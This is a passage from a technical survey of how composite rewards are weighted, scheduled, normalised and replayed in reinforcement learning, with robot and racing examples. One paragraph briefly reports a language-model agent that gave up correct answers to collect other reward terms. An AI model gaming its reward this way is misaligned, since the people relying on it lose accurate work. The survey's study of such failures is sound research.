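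They used their decomposed critic to diagnose this. Early on, the fall penalty influenced the actor's update more than the forward reward did, and this reversed as the agent improved. The predicted value of forward progress and the actual return from it were both near zero, which meant that the robot hardly moved in many episodes. They concluded that the fall penalty was probably suppressing exploration.

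To fix this, they multiplied the fall penalty by a weight that rose from 0.01 to 1 during training and left all other weights alone. The penalty is normally 100 points in this environment, so it started at about 1. Over ten trials, the robot made significantly more forward progress in the first 200,000 training steps than with a constant weight, and it learned faster. The forward reward dominated the actor's updates from early in training. Because the weight ended at 1, the agent finished training on the original reward.

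The schedule they give is

$$w_{\text{fall}}(t)=\tanh\big(\beta\,|t-\tau|_+\big),\qquad \tau=100,\quad \beta=0.0004$$

where $t$ is the number of training steps and $|x|_+$ equals $x$, or 0.01 when $x$ is negative. The printed constants don't match the description. MacGlashan and colleagues state that the weight came close to 1 after a million steps, but the formula reaches 0.96 after about 5,000. Before step 100 it gives 0.000004 instead of 0.01. If $t$ counted hundreds of steps, the rise would fit the description, though the starting value still wouldn't. A developer who copies the schedule should plot it first.

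Critic error may not be why this robot stood still. The critic predicted almost no forward progress, which was correct for the current policy because the robot made almost none. An exact critic might also have kept the robot still if every small step forward from standing made a fall more likely. In that case, the schedule fixed an exploration problem rather than neglect in the strict sense. MacGlashan and colleagues also note that their agent eventually learns a good policy in this environment without the schedule, so the schedule helped it learn faster.

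With this method, a robot that receives almost no penalty for falling will fall more often while it learns. These falls are harmless in simulation but could damage a real robot.

### Learning the task first

Reward curricula apply the same idea to whole groups of terms. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions* (Freitag, Ceder and colleagues, 2024) splits the reward into a base reward $r_b$, which teaches the task, and a constraint reward $r_c$, which describes how the robot should behave while doing it. Training begins with $r_b$ alone and later switches to the full reward, $r_b+w_c r_c$. The replay buffer stores the base reward and the full reward for each transition, so after the switch the agent can reuse all its earlier data with the full reward.

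The switch to the full reward depends on how well the actor fits the critic. In TD3, the actor's loss is the negative of the critic's estimate for the actor's own actions. Freitag and colleagues switched once this loss had stayed below −50 for 20,000 steps, meaning the critic had predicted a return above 50 throughout. For SAC, they used the same quantity without the randomness bonus.

This measures predicted success, so a critic that overestimates could trigger the switch too early. How strict the threshold is also depends on the discount factor. In these simulated control tasks, the base reward is at most 1 per step, so the highest possible Q-value is 100 with the discount factor of 0.99 used for SAC, and 1,000 with the 0.999 used for TD3 (ignoring the time limit). A threshold of 50 is therefore half the maximum for SAC but only 5% of it for TD3.

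They tested the method on 15 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard collection of simulated control problems, with an added penalty for large actions. The curriculum helped most on tasks the agent could learn without the penalty but struggled to learn with it. In one task, a mechanical finger has to keep an object spinning. Ordinary TD3 with a strong penalty learned only to keep its actions small, while the curriculum version learned to spin the object. The curriculum made little difference on tasks where small actions worked well anyway, such as balancing a pole, or on tasks the agent couldn't learn even without the penalty.

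Freitag and colleagues tested why the curriculum helped, using three tasks where it had worked. Resetting the networks at the switch made the results much worse, but emptying the replay buffer hardly mattered. The main benefit therefore came from starting the second stage with networks that had already learned the task. Switching after a fixed eighth, third or half of training also beat having no curriculum, and the automatic rule did at least as well as the fixed times.

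The method had two weaknesses. A policy that had learned the task sometimes got worse after the switch. If the actor's loss never crosses the threshold, the agent never trains on the constraint terms. On a hard version of a finger-turning task, with the constraint weight at 1, only two of four runs reached the second stage.

Freitag, Åkesson and Chehreghani (2026), in *Decoupling Task and Behavior*, revised the method. The reward became

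$$r_w=(1-w)\,r_{\text{base}}+w\,r_{\text{aux}}$$

where $r_{\text{aux}}$ collects the behaviour terms and $w$ rises gradually from 0 to its target. They also replaced the switching rule, since a good threshold differs between tasks and algorithms. The new rule starts the second stage when the base reward has levelled off and is at least 1.5 times what random actions earn.

The experiments compared the curriculum with ordinary training on the full reward, using SAC and TD3 with three runs per setting. They covered 12 Control Suite tasks, four robot-arm tasks and one task in which a mobile robot had to reach a goal. Every task's reward included behaviour terms, such as penalties for acceleration or jerky movement.

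| Tasks | Measure | Full reward from the start | Curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control Suite, $w=0.5$ | Base reward | 0.419 | 0.594 |
| Control Suite, $w=0.5$ | Full reward | 0.637 | 0.690 |
| Robot arm, $w=0.25$ | Success rate | 62.1% | 97.6% |
| Robot arm, $w=0.25$ | Full reward | 0.282 | 0.349 |
| Mobile robot, several weights | Success rate | 52.4% | 65.8% |

In the Control Suite experiments, the curriculum raised the base reward but lowered the behaviour reward. At $w = 0.5$ the full reward is the plain average of the two, so the behaviour reward must have fallen from about 0.855 to 0.786. With ordinary training, the agents had satisfied the behaviour terms by doing worse on the task, and the curriculum moved them to a better trade-off.

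The curriculum's benefit is less clear on the mobile robot. The curriculum version of TD3 reached the goal at least as often as ordinary TD3, but its average reward was slightly lower. Ordinary TD3 used smaller actions and took somewhat longer. A designer who prefers the curriculum's policy despite its lower reward should probably give the goal more weight.

A curriculum also can't stop an agent from unlearning the task if the final weights strongly favour smooth movement over finishing it, because the second stage trains on the same objective as ordinary training. On the robot-arm tasks, the curriculum agents kept a success rate of about 100% at $w = 0.25$, but the rate for every method fell to nearly zero at $w = 0.75$.

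The timing and speed of the transition mattered little. Freitag and colleagues compared three automatic switching rules, including the old one based on actor fit, with switches at fixed times. Only a switch at 250,000 steps did noticeably worse, and even that clearly beat training on the full reward from the start. Raising $w$ suddenly or over as many as 200,000 steps gave similar results, though slower changes did slightly better.

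Resetting the networks at the switch now had only a temporary effect, and final performance was similar with or without a reset. This seems to contradict the 2024 result, but the test covered only two tasks with two runs each. The gradual schedule may also explain the difference. After a reset, $w$ was still close to zero, so the new networks could relearn the task from a buffer full of useful experience before the behaviour terms gained much weight. In 2024, the full reward applied immediately.

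These curricula mainly protect task terms from penalties that would otherwise dominate early in training. They may help a neglected penalty less, because they withhold it at the start. Learning to walk before the energy penalty applies can help the walker, since a robot that no longer falls can learn the value of gentle steps. But if the first stage fills the buffer with forceful gaits, the critic still has little data on small torques when the energy term is added. If that term's final weight is small, critic error can also obscure it as easily as before.

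### Scaling the terms automatically

Setting weights by hand is difficult partly because the terms come in different units, such as metres per second and squared torques. Normalisation automates some of this work. PopArt rescales the critic's targets as $(y-\mu)/\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are running estimates of their mean and standard deviation, and adjusts the network's last layer so that its predictions on the original scale stay the same when $\mu$ and $\sigma$ change. This helps one network learn values of very different sizes, but it doesn't resolve conflicts between terms.

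Newer methods rescale the advantages (how much better each action is than the policy's average) that train the actor. Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution*, present GCR-PPO, a version of PPO whose critic has an output for each reward term. From these outputs it computes an advantage $A_i$ for each term, and it divides all of them by one common scale:

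$$\hat A_i=\frac{A_i-\text{mean}(A_i)}{\text{SD}\big(\sum_j A_j\big)}$$

GDPO (Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization), a 2026 method for training language models, gives each term its own scale instead. Kim, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *DECOMPOSER*, used it to train a model that turns digital music files into short programs that play the same music. One reward measures how faithfully a program reproduces the music, and the other how readable its code is. For each piece, the model writes a group of programs, and the algorithm compares their rewards $r_i$ directly, without a critic:

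$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_i)}{\text{SD}(r_i)},\qquad \hat A=\sum_i w_i\hat A_i$$

The more usual method, GRPO, adds the weighted rewards first and normalises the sum.

To see the difference, suppose a batch contains four kinds of step in equal numbers. Good progress gives an advantage of 10 and poor progress −10, while economical steps gain 1 and wasteful ones lose 1. The standard deviations are 10 for progress, 1 for energy and 10.05 for the sum. With weights of 1 after the scaling, the two schemes give these totals:

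| Progress | Energy | Total on a common scale | Total on separate scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| +10 | +1 | +1.09 | +2 |
| +10 | −1 | +0.90 | 0 |
| −10 | +1 | −0.90 | 0 |
| −10 | −1 | −1.09 | −2 |

Progress still counts ten times as much as energy on the common scale, but separate scales make the two count equally, so a fast but wasteful step scores the same as a slow but economical one. Separate scales restore the small term's influence but discard the ratio set by the original weights. A designer who wants that ratio in this batch has to set $w_i$ to 10 for progress and 1 for energy.

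In *Multi-critic Learning for Whole-body End-effector Twist Tracking*, Vijayan, Cramariuc and colleagues (2025) trained a four-legged robot with an arm to walk and to move its hand along a given path. They used one critic for the walking rewards, one for the arm rewards and one for the rewards on foot timing. The algorithm, again based on PPO, normalised each critic's advantages before adding them up. When they multiplied all the rewards in the walking group or the arm group by 5 or 10, the robot with three critics behaved much the same, but a robot trained with a single critic learned only the task with the larger rewards.

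Vijayan and colleagues present this as robustness to the choice of weights. It follows largely from the formula, because multiplying a group's rewards by 10 also multiplies their standard deviation by 10, and the factor cancels. This helps when the relative sizes of the rewards are arbitrary. But the designer can no longer make walking matter more by raising all the walking rewards, and would have to apply a weight after the normalisation instead. Weights within a group still have their usual effect.

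A common scale, by contrast, can hardly revive a neglected term by itself. The scaled advantages add up to the same total that ordinary PPO gets when it normalises the summed advantage. GCR-PPO's main change comes afterwards, when it compares the gradients of the different terms. CAGrad, in the earlier experiments, adjusted conflicting gradients in the critic. GCR-PPO does this in the actor and ranks the terms. If the gradient $g_i$ of a penalty such as energy opposes the gradient $g_j$ of a task term, it removes the opposing part:

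$$g_i\leftarrow g_i-\frac{g_i\cdot g_j}{\|g_j\|^2}\,g_j$$

For example, suppose the actor has two parameters, the task gradient is (4, 0) and the energy gradient is (−1, 1). The formula changes the energy gradient to (0, 1), so the sum becomes (4, 1) instead of (3, 1). The energy term still affects the second parameter but no longer reduces the update to the first.

On 13 simulated robot tasks, GCR-PPO scored 4.6% higher than PPO on average and beat it on ten. The gain was generally larger where more terms conflicted. On one humanoid task the return rose from 277 to 330, while on one four-legged robot task it fell slightly but significantly. On two further tasks with many extra objectives, the average improvement was 41%, nearly all of it from humanoid running.

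The ablation suggests that separate advantages weren't enough. With separate critic outputs but no gradient projection, performance rose by only 2.1% on the 13 tasks and fell by 12% on the two extra tasks. Projection without priorities raised performance by 4.8% on the 13 tasks but lowered it by 17% on the other two.

GCR-PPO gives the task priority over the penalties, so it is a poor choice for bringing back a neglected penalty. At the best trade-off between speed and energy, their gradients are equal and opposite. The projection would remove the energy gradient completely, and the actor would keep increasing speed. So in principle GCR-PPO permanently changes the objective, although scores on the original summed reward mostly improved in these experiments. To protect a safety penalty, a developer would have to class it as a task term.

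### When equal influence is the wrong aim

The main objection to separate scales is that a term may be small because the designer intended it to be. Normalising the advantages gives term $i$ an effective weight of $w_i/\text{SD}(r_i)$, which also changes during training. Suppose the standard deviation of a robot's energy scores falls from 1 to 0.1 as it learns to walk efficiently. A difference of 0.1 points then affects the actor as much as a difference of 1 point did before, so the weight of energy relative to the other terms may rise tenfold without the designer choosing this.

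This can be useful when a reward is rare. If one of 16 programs passes a test, that program gets an advantage of 3.9 from the test, compared with 1.0 when half pass. But if none passes, the term gives the model nothing to learn from, however large its weight.

Equalising the terms can also weaken the most important one. The language-model agent in *What Broke & Why* sacrificed correct answers to pursue four other reward terms, and giving all five the same scale and weight wouldn't prevent this. If the terms varied independently, correctness would account for a fifth of the variance in the advantage, and the model could still earn the other four rewards with a wrong answer.

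Kim and colleagues handled their most basic requirement differently. If a program failed to run, the algorithm replaced its faithfulness and readability rewards with a penalty, so the model couldn't gain anything from readable code that didn't work. A designer could treat correctness the same way and reward the other qualities only when the answer is right. This also changes the reward permanently, but it makes the priority explicit.

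Safe reinforcement learning methods that use Lagrange multipliers also change a weight during training, but they require a set limit. Freitag and colleagues point out that energy use and smoothness usually have no natural limit, because the designer wants as little wasted energy and jerking as the task allows.

Fulfillment Priority Logic, proposed in 2025 for continuous control, lets a designer write a logical formula for which objectives matter and which take priority, and combines them non-linearly. A geometric mean shows how a non-linear rule can keep an agent from sacrificing one term. If a walker scores 0.9 out of 1 for progress and 0.1 for energy, its ordinary average is 0.5, the same as for a walker that scores 0.5 on both. The geometric mean is 0.3 for the uneven walker and 0.5 for the balanced one. But such a rule changes the objective rather than improving how the agent learns the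 original one. It can also expose the agent to the value function interference that Vamplew and colleagues described.

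## Can replaying different experience bring a neglected term back?

A developer can change which stored transitions the critic learns from without changing the reward or its weights. Uniform sampling gives every transition in the replay buffer the same chance of being drawn, so rare events have little effect on the critic. If a robot collides with something in 1 of every 10,000 steps, a collision appears on average about once in every 39 batches of 256 transitions. Kang and colleagues showed that the agent draws its earliest transitions most often over a run, which further reduces the effect of events that begin late in training.

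### Sampling by TD error

Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015), in *Prioritized Experience Replay*, proposed drawing a transition more often when its TD error is large, since the critic probably has more to learn from it. Transition $i$ gets a priority $p_i=|\delta_i|+\varepsilon$, where $\delta_i$ is its TD error and the small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps every transition in play. The chance of drawing it is

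$$P(i)=\frac{p_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_k p_k^{\alpha}}$$

With $\alpha=0$, sampling is uniform. At their setting of $\alpha=0.6$, a transition with an error of 10 comes up about six times as often as one with an error of 0.5.

New transitions enter with the highest priority so far, so that the agent soon replays each of them at least once. The algorithm then updates a transition's priority only when the agent replays it, because recomputing a million errors at every step would take too long. If a transition had a small error the first time, the agent may therefore not replay it again for a long time, even if the critic has since become wrong about it.

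This sampling changes the average that the critic fits. To correct for that, the algorithm multiplies each update by

$$w_i=\left(\frac{1}{N\,P(i)}\right)^{\beta}$$

where $N$ is the number of stored transitions, and rescales these factors so that the largest is 1. The exponent $\beta$ rises from 0.4 to 1 during training. At 0.4, the six-to-one preference shrinks to a net emphasis of about three to one. At 1 it disappears, because a transition that comes up six times as often gets a sixth of the weight each time.

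With the full correction, the expected update is the same as under uniform sampling, apart from a constant factor. The critic takes many small steps on a surprising transition instead of a few large ones, which is safer for a neural network. But it still minimises the ordinary loss, in which a small reward term counts for as little as before.

Prioritised replay worked well for DQN, which beat its uniformly sampled version on 41 of 49 Atari games.

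### When the total hides the term

The method suits rare, large penalties. If an unexpected collision reduces the reward by 100 points and ordinary TD errors are around 1, the agent draws the collision about 16 times as often as an ordinary step. That raises its appearances from 0.026 to 0.4 per batch, at least until the critic learns to predict it.

It works much less well for small, steady reward terms. When the walker's critic left out energy altogether, its Bellman error was only 0.22, although its Q-values were off by 21.6 points. A transition with a progress error of 10 would be replayed ten times as often as one with an error of 0.22.

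As the critic improves, the larger errors should shrink, making the energy error more prominent. But some errors never shrink. While MacGlashan and colleagues' lander waited for its landing bonus, its inputs stayed the same, so even the best possible prediction was off by several points. Prioritised replay would keep returning to those steps, although the critic could learn nothing from them. Schaul and colleagues warn that TD error can be a poor guide when rewards are noisy.

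Errors in different terms can also cancel. If the critic has a separate output for each term, and all outputs use the same next action, the total TD error is the weighted sum of the terms' errors:

$$\delta=\sum_i w_i\,\delta_i$$

If the critic's errors, after multiplying by the reward weights $w_i$, are +2 on progress and −2 on energy, the total error is zero, so the transition gets the lowest possible priority even though both predictions are wrong.

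An agent with separate outputs could rank transitions by their worst term instead:

$$p=\max_i\frac{|\delta_i|}{\sigma_i}$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the typical size of term $i$'s TD error. Suppose typical errors are 10 for progress and 0.25 for energy. A transition with a progress error of 10 has a priority of 1, and one with an energy error of 0.5 has a priority of 2, so the energy transition now comes up 1.5 times as often. The actor still follows the original weights. This is an inference from the formula, and only an experiment could show whether it helps. It would also inherit the problem with noise, since a term with unpredictable rewards would keep a high priority for good.

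### Large errors and the actor

Prioritised replay has worked less well in actor-critic agents than in DQN, often doing no better than uniform sampling and sometimes worse. Saglam, Mutlu and colleagues (2022), in *Actor Prioritized Experience Replay*, argue that transitions with large TD errors are bad training data for the actor. Leaving randomness aside, the TD error is

$$\delta=\big[Q^\pi(s,a)-Q_\theta(s,a)\big]+\gamma\big[Q_\theta(s',a')-Q^\pi(s',a')\big]$$

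so it can be large only if the critic is wrong about the present state, the next one or both. With $\gamma=0.99$ and a TD error of 10, at least one of the two estimates must be off by 5 points or more. The actor's update takes only the states from the batch and replaces the stored actions with its own. A batch chosen for large errors therefore trains the actor in states where the critic is least reliable.

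The argument is plausible but not a proof. Saglam and colleagues show that a larger TD error accompanies a larger value error for only some transitions. Their derivation also treats the actor's gradient as proportional to the estimated Q-value, but TD3's actor follows the slope of that estimate with respect to the action, so an error that is the same for all actions would not affect its update.

Their remedy, LA3P, trains both networks on the same uniform sample for half of each batch. For the other half, the critic gets transitions with large TD errors, and the actor gets a separate sample that favours small errors. The networks share half their data because the critic's targets depend on the actor's choices, and training the two on entirely different states can make learning unstable.

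LA3P also adopts an earlier correction to the loss, since squared error combined with prioritised sampling gives outliers too much influence. For the prioritised half, the loss grows only linearly once an error exceeds 1, and the priority becomes

$$p=\max(|\delta|^{0.4},\,1)$$

The critic then samples a transition with an error of 10 about 2.5 times as often as one with an error of 0.5, and the actor does the reverse. All transitions with errors below 1 have the same priority. If a walker's critic omits the energy term and this produces a Bellman error of 0.22, the critic won't sample the affected transitions more often unless the developer rescales the reward.

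Across eight simulated control tasks with ten runs each, LA3P had the highest average return on all eight with TD3 and on six with SAC. Ordinary prioritised replay with TD3 did worse than uniform sampling on five tasks, mostly by small margins. The table gives average returns for TD3 when parts of LA3P are changed.

| Version | Ant | HalfCheetah | Humanoid | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete LA3P | 5,197 | 11,225 | 5,131 | 4,777 |
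| Without the correction for the prioritised half | 3,409 | 4,580 | 3,585 | 3,262 |
| Without the shared half | 4,432 | 10,483 | 5,059 | 4,255 |
| Shared half favours small errors | 3,485 | 10,992 | 3,938 | 4,438 |

On every task, removing the loss correction hurt performance more than removing the shared half, which Saglam and colleagues call the most crucial component. They kept the actor's small-error sample, the central idea, in every version, so the ablation can't measure how much it contributes.

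*Enhancing Deep Deterministic Policy Gradients on Continuous Control Tasks* (Lorasdagi, Cicek and colleagues, 2025) uses completely separate batches for the critic and the actor. Its method, DPER, trains the critic with prioritised replay. For the actor, it draws a few candidate batches and keeps the one whose stored actions are closest to what the current actor would do. In tests with TD3 on six tasks, ordinary prioritised replay failed to learn a useful policy on BipedalWalker and LunarLander, while DPER learned on all six and beat both alternatives on most.

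DPER also learned on every task when the critic's batches were sampled uniformly, so the benefit seems to come from the actor's batch rather than from giving the critic samples with larger errors. The main comparison somewhat overstates DPER's advantage because it uses the best number of candidate batches for each task. The fastest version took 5.2 hours for a million steps, versus 1.7 hours with uniform sampling.

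Neither experiment reports results by reward term. Training the actor more on states with small errors could even slow its response to a rare penalty, because the critic's errors are probably largest in the states just before a collision.

### Surprising rewards and reliable targets

An agent can also rank transitions by the error in its prediction of the immediate reward alone, as Yamani, Xing and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Reward Prediction Error Prioritisation in Experience Replay*. Their critic has extra outputs that predict this reward and the next state.

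The method had the highest average return on five of six tasks with TD3 and four of six with SAC, but the uncertainty is large. On Ant with TD3, the method scored 3,791 ± 2,119, compared with 3,248 ± 803 for uniform sampling. The results tables also sometimes list identical figures for different methods, so small differences are weak evidence.

Ranking experience by reward error could make the agent replay collisions more often, since they are hard to predict. It would help less with the walker's energy term. The energy cost of a step is a simple function of the torques, so the network should soon predict it accurately, and the priority would drop. The Q-value estimate might still leave out this cost, which has to be summed over hundreds of steps.

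Another approach is to ask whether a target is worth learning from. If the estimate for the next state is badly wrong, fitting the target only copies the mistake backwards. A 2020 method called DisCor (Distribution Correction) therefore gives more weight to transitions with accurate targets. The true error is unknown, so a second network estimates an upper bound for it, $\Delta$, from the recursion

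$$\Delta_k(s,a)=\big|Q_k(s,a)-y_k(s,a)\big|+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta_{k-1}(s',a')\big]$$

where $y_k$ is the average target in round $k$. The bound adds the critic's present misfit to whatever error the target brings in from the next state.

*Regret Minimization Experience Replay in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example in which both TD error and target accuracy favour the worse action. An agent can turn left, which earns 2 points and ends the episode, or turn right, which earns 1 point and leads to the next state. Turning right until the last state is best and earns 5 points in total. If all value estimates start at zero, turning left has the larger TD error, and its target is more accurate because nothing follows it. Prioritised replay and DisCor therefore both concentrate on turning left, and both needed more rounds than unweighted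 updates to reach the best policy.

The example resembles a composite reward with one immediate term and one delayed term. A sampling rule can improve the critic's accuracy where that accuracy matters little for choosing the best action.

Liu and colleagues therefore asked which weights would minimise regret, the gap in return between the best policy and the current one. For continuous actions, their approximate answer is proportional to

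$$\frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}\;e^{-|Q_k(s,a)-Q^*(s,a)|}\;\big|Q_k(s,a)-y_k(s,a)\big|$$

The first factor compares how often the current policy visits a state-action pair with how often that pair appears in the buffer. The second gives more weight to estimates that end up close to the best policy's values $Q^*$. The third is the fitting error that remains after the update.

An agent can't compute the last two factors in advance. The practical version, ReMERN, drops the misfit and replaces the second factor with $e^{-\gamma\mathbb{E}[\Delta(s',a')]}$, which uses DisCor's error estimate. If two transitions are otherwise alike and their next states have estimated errors of 1 and 3, the first gets about seven times the weight of the second.

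A simpler version, ReMERT, omits the second network and assumes that targets are more accurate near the end of an episode, because fewer estimates feed into them there. Liu and colleagues report that both versions beat earlier prioritised methods on simulated robots and Atari games. A walker's early episodes end in falls, so ReMERT might give extra weight to the experience from which the critic wrongly linked small torques to falling. The first factor would partly offset this once the current policy no longer resembles the early policies.

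### Event tables

A developer often knows which experience matters for a reward term, but none of these scores uses that knowledge. *Event Tables for Efficient Experience Replay* (Kompella, Walsh and colleagues, 2022) lets the developer name the events, such as reaching a goal, overtaking a car or leaving the track. Each event has a condition that a program can check and a history length $\tau$. The method, Stratified Sampling from Event Tables (SSET), works as follows.

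The agent stores every transition in a default table, an ordinary replay buffer. It also keeps a temporary record of the current episode. When a new state meets an event's condition, the agent copies the last $\tau$ transitions from that record into the event's own table. Each table has a fixed capacity and discards its oldest entries when full.

Each training batch then takes a fixed share from every event table and the rest from the default table. Within a table, the sampler draws single transitions at random rather than whole sequences, so a batch doesn't fill up with near-identical steps. It skips a table until the table holds a minimum amount of data, which prevents the critic from overfitting to one or two early events. SAC or another off-policy algorithm then trains on the batch as usual.

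If a tenth of each batch comes from a collision table with 50-step histories, the table supplies 25.6 transitions per batch, of which 1 in 50 is a collision. For the collision that happens in 1 of 10,000 steps, this raises the average number per batch from 0.026 to about 0.5, a twentyfold increase. All other experience keeps 90% of its former share.

The collision table also keeps old collisions for longer. Once the robot has learned to avoid obstacles, the default table fills with safe driving, but the collision table discards an entry only when a new collision replaces it.

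Unlike simply repeating the event, this method also replays the history that led up to it. Bootstrapping passes a penalty back one step at a time, so the critic can learn that a state two steps before the collision is dangerous only after it has learned this about the state one step before. If the table held only the collisions, a batch would contain about 26 of them, but the steps leading up to them would still appear 0.023 times each. The critic would estimate the penalty for hitting the wall precisely but be slow to learn when to brake. With 50-step histories, each stage of the approach appears about as often as the collision.

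### What the theorem covers

Kompella and colleagues prove that event tables can reduce the amount of data needed to learn. They start from a known bound on the number of samples that Q-learning needs to get close to the best policy's values. Let $n$ be the number of event tables, $\eta$ their combined share of the batch and $m$ a whole number. If every history satisfies

$$\tau_i\le\frac{(1-\eta)^m}{(m+1)\,n\,\mu}$$

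then the new bound is at most $(1-\eta)^{2m}$ times the old one. In the proof, $\mu$ limits how often the event states occur in ordinary data. With one table, a share of 0.1, histories of 50 steps and an event in 1 of 10,000 steps, $m$ can be as high as 20. The bound then falls to $0.9^{40}$, or about 1.5% of its former value.

This compares two guarantees, so actual training won't necessarily be 68 times faster. The theorem also requires a finite number of states and actions, a separate stored value for each state-action pair, and a fixed data-collecting policy that can reach every pair. A deep actor-critic agent meets none of these three conditions. The result holds with a certain probability, for states from which the tables are likely to contain the best path.

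The formal definition of an event is more restrictive than the explanation around it. Apart from the final states of the best policy, a state counts as an event only if the best policy's share of time there exceeds the data-collecting policy's share by at least $1-\mu$. A 50-step path that passes once through a gap between two rooms spends only about 2% of its time there, so $\mu$ would have to be at least 0.98 for the gap to count. Under the condition on $\tau$, any improvement would then require histories shorter than one step. The over-sampling step of the proof uses the definition only to show that event states are rare in ordinary data, so the idea may well hold under a weaker definition.

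A more important limit for neglected penalties is that the theorem covers events that the best policy seeks out, and a collision is an event it avoids. Kompella and colleagues still recommend tables for such events, based on experiments rather than the theorem, because a network may otherwise forget the penalty for states near those the agent visits.

### When over-sampling exaggerates a risk

An event table changes how likely an outcome appears to the critic. Suppose a buffer of a million transitions contains 10,000 cases of a risky manoeuvre, and 100 of them ended in the buffer's only collisions. The true risk is 1%. The collision table holds the 100 histories of 50 steps that led to those collisions, or 5,000 transitions, and supplies a tenth of each batch. If none of the safe manoeuvres falls within those histories, collisions make up 19% of the manoeuvres that the critic sees. With a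 penalty of 100 points per collision, the expected penalty appears to be 19 points instead of 1.

The remedy for neglecting collisions would then make the agent neglect progress and avoid a manoeuvre that might be well worth its risk.

Importance weights can correct this, as they do in prioritised replay. A transition's weight is its true share of the data divided by its share of the batches. In this example, the weight is about 0.05 for the manoeuvres that ended in a collision and 1.11 for the safe ones, which restores the risk of 1%. Kompella and colleagues give a different formula for transitions in the event tables. Here it produces a weight of about 0.90, which would lower the apparent risk only to 16%. The ordinary ratio is therefore the better choice for a developer who needs accurate risks.

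No correction is necessary in a deterministic environment, because an action always has the same outcome. In their mildly random environments, Kompella and colleagues used longer histories instead of a correction, which brought more of the harmless outcomes into the event tables. They warn that a full correction can slow learning. A full correction also gives up some of the benefit, because the corrected loss again weights collisions only by how often they happened. The smaller, more frequent updates still help, as does the table's protection of old events.

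### Results in mazes and on simulated robots

The first experiments used MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds, with 30 runs per method. In a world of three rooms, the events were passing through a gap between rooms and reaching the goal. Agents learned faster and more steadily with event tables than with uniform sampling. Prioritised replay also sped up learning, but its results varied much more between runs. Using TD-error priorities inside each event table worked best.

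On a longer obstacle course with spikes, lava, keys and locked doors, the agent learned better with an event for each kind of obstacle and histories of 50 steps than with a single event for reaching the end, no matter how long that event's history was. Early in training, a long history that ends at a distant goal contains many poor actions, and the shorter stretches marked by intermediate events are more useful.

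In another experiment, which more closely resembles neglect, the agent faced one of three tasks at random in each episode: avoiding lava, finding a gap or opening the right door. Under uniform sampling, the two easier tasks dominated what the value function learned, and the agent never mastered the door task. With event tables, it learned and retained all three skills. Adding CAGrad, the method that MacGlashan and colleagues used for conflicting gradients, to the event tables made the agent learn the door task sooner, but strong CAGrad settings lowered the agent's final performance.

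Old penalties also kept affecting the agents' behaviour for longer. In the obstacle course, agents with uniform or prioritised replay could at first reach the goal from a starting square slightly away from the usual one, but they lost this ability as training went on. Kompella and colleagues suspect that the critic's estimates around the nearby spikes deteriorated because these agents had stopped visiting them. Agents with a table for hitting spikes kept the ability.

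Poorly chosen events mostly did no better than uniform sampling, and they did harm when their tables took up too much of the batch. The advice is to keep the event tables below about 30% of the batch in total unless the events are carefully designed, and to start with equal shares.

For walking robots trained with SAC, the events were rewards above certain thresholds. Event-based sampling needed roughly half as many training epochs as uniform sampling, while prioritised replay at best matched uniform sampling and got worse as $\alpha$ rose. Kompella and colleagues suggest that frequent rewards make TD errors too volatile to guide the sampling.

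Those thresholds are a poor choice for a developer worried about a small term. On Walker2D they were 4, 5, 6 and 7 points per step. The robot gets 1 point for being upright and loses almost nothing for energy use, so a reward above 4 means a speed above 3 metres per second. The tables fill up with fast steps, however much energy they use, and the critic trains even more on the term that already dominates. Total return can rise while the energy term stays neglected.

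### Remembering a penalty at racing speed

The most relevant results come from *Gran Turismo Sport*, a realistic car-racing game. The agent drove alone on a track, and its reward combined progress with penalties for leaving the course, hitting walls and letting the tyres slip. As it improved, it rarely left the course, so the buffer filled with clean driving, at roughly 1,200 steps per lap. With uniform sampling, its behaviour then began to cycle. It stayed on the track for several epochs, started cutting corners as though the penalty no longer existed, incurred the penalty again and returned to clean laps.

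Kompella and colleagues added one event table, which supplied 1% of the batch. The event occurred once the car had left the track and been back on it for two seconds. The history covered seven seconds, or 70 steps, to include both the mistake and the recovery. The results cover policies from epochs 1,000 to 2,000.

| Measure | Uniform sampling | Event table |
|---|---|---|
| Policies that left the track, average run | 25.3% | 11.1% |
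| Policies that left the track, best run | 21.0% | 4.0% |
| Policies that left the track, worst run | 30.5% | 18.0% |
| Average best lap, in seconds | 114.50 | 114.62 |

Even the worst run with the event table left the track less often than the best run without it. A second version, with shorter times for the event and its history, gave nearly the same result. The reward and its weights were the same throughout, so the improvement must have come from what the agent replayed.

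This is good evidence that resampling can restore a penalty's effect on behaviour. It doesn't quite show that the penalty had been neglected in the strict sense, because the reported results don't include the critic's predictions for the off-course term or the total reward. The agent with the event table was also about a tenth of a second slower per lap, so over-sampling could have exaggerated the danger and made that agent slightly too cautious. However, the swings in the other agent's behaviour are hard to explain as a deliberate trade-off.

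In a second racing experiment, the agent had to overtake a car by using its slipstream, the zone of reduced drag behind it. One table held experience with a strong slipstream and another held experience of winning, and each supplied 10% of the batch. All five runs won consistently by epoch 110. With uniform sampling, the five runs took 70 to 505 epochs to start winning, so the main benefit was reliability.

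### Choosing events for a neglected term

The racing penalty had its own event, defined by what the penalty was meant to prevent. For a walker that wastes energy, a developer could define an event as 50 consecutive steps with every torque below 0.45 and no fall. Its table would collect examples of gentle walking, which the critic must be trained on to correct its false link between small torques and falling. A table for large energy penalties would mostly hold more of the forceful gait that already fills the buffer.

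Splitting the buffer by the sign of the total reward would be simpler than splitting it by reward term, but on the walker it would put almost everything in one bucket. Uprightness and speed outweigh energy there, so nearly every step earns a positive total. Schaul and colleagues mention a 2015 method for text-based games that used this kind of split and drew a fixed fraction of samples from each bucket. Splitting by reward term avoids the imbalance if the buffer stores the terms separately.

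Repeated draws have a drawback when events are few. If the gentle-walking table holds a single 50-step stretch and supplies a tenth of each batch, each transition is drawn about once every two batches. The critic could memorise that stretch and learn little about gentle walking in general. Setting a minimum size for the table guards against this, but sampling from the table then starts later.

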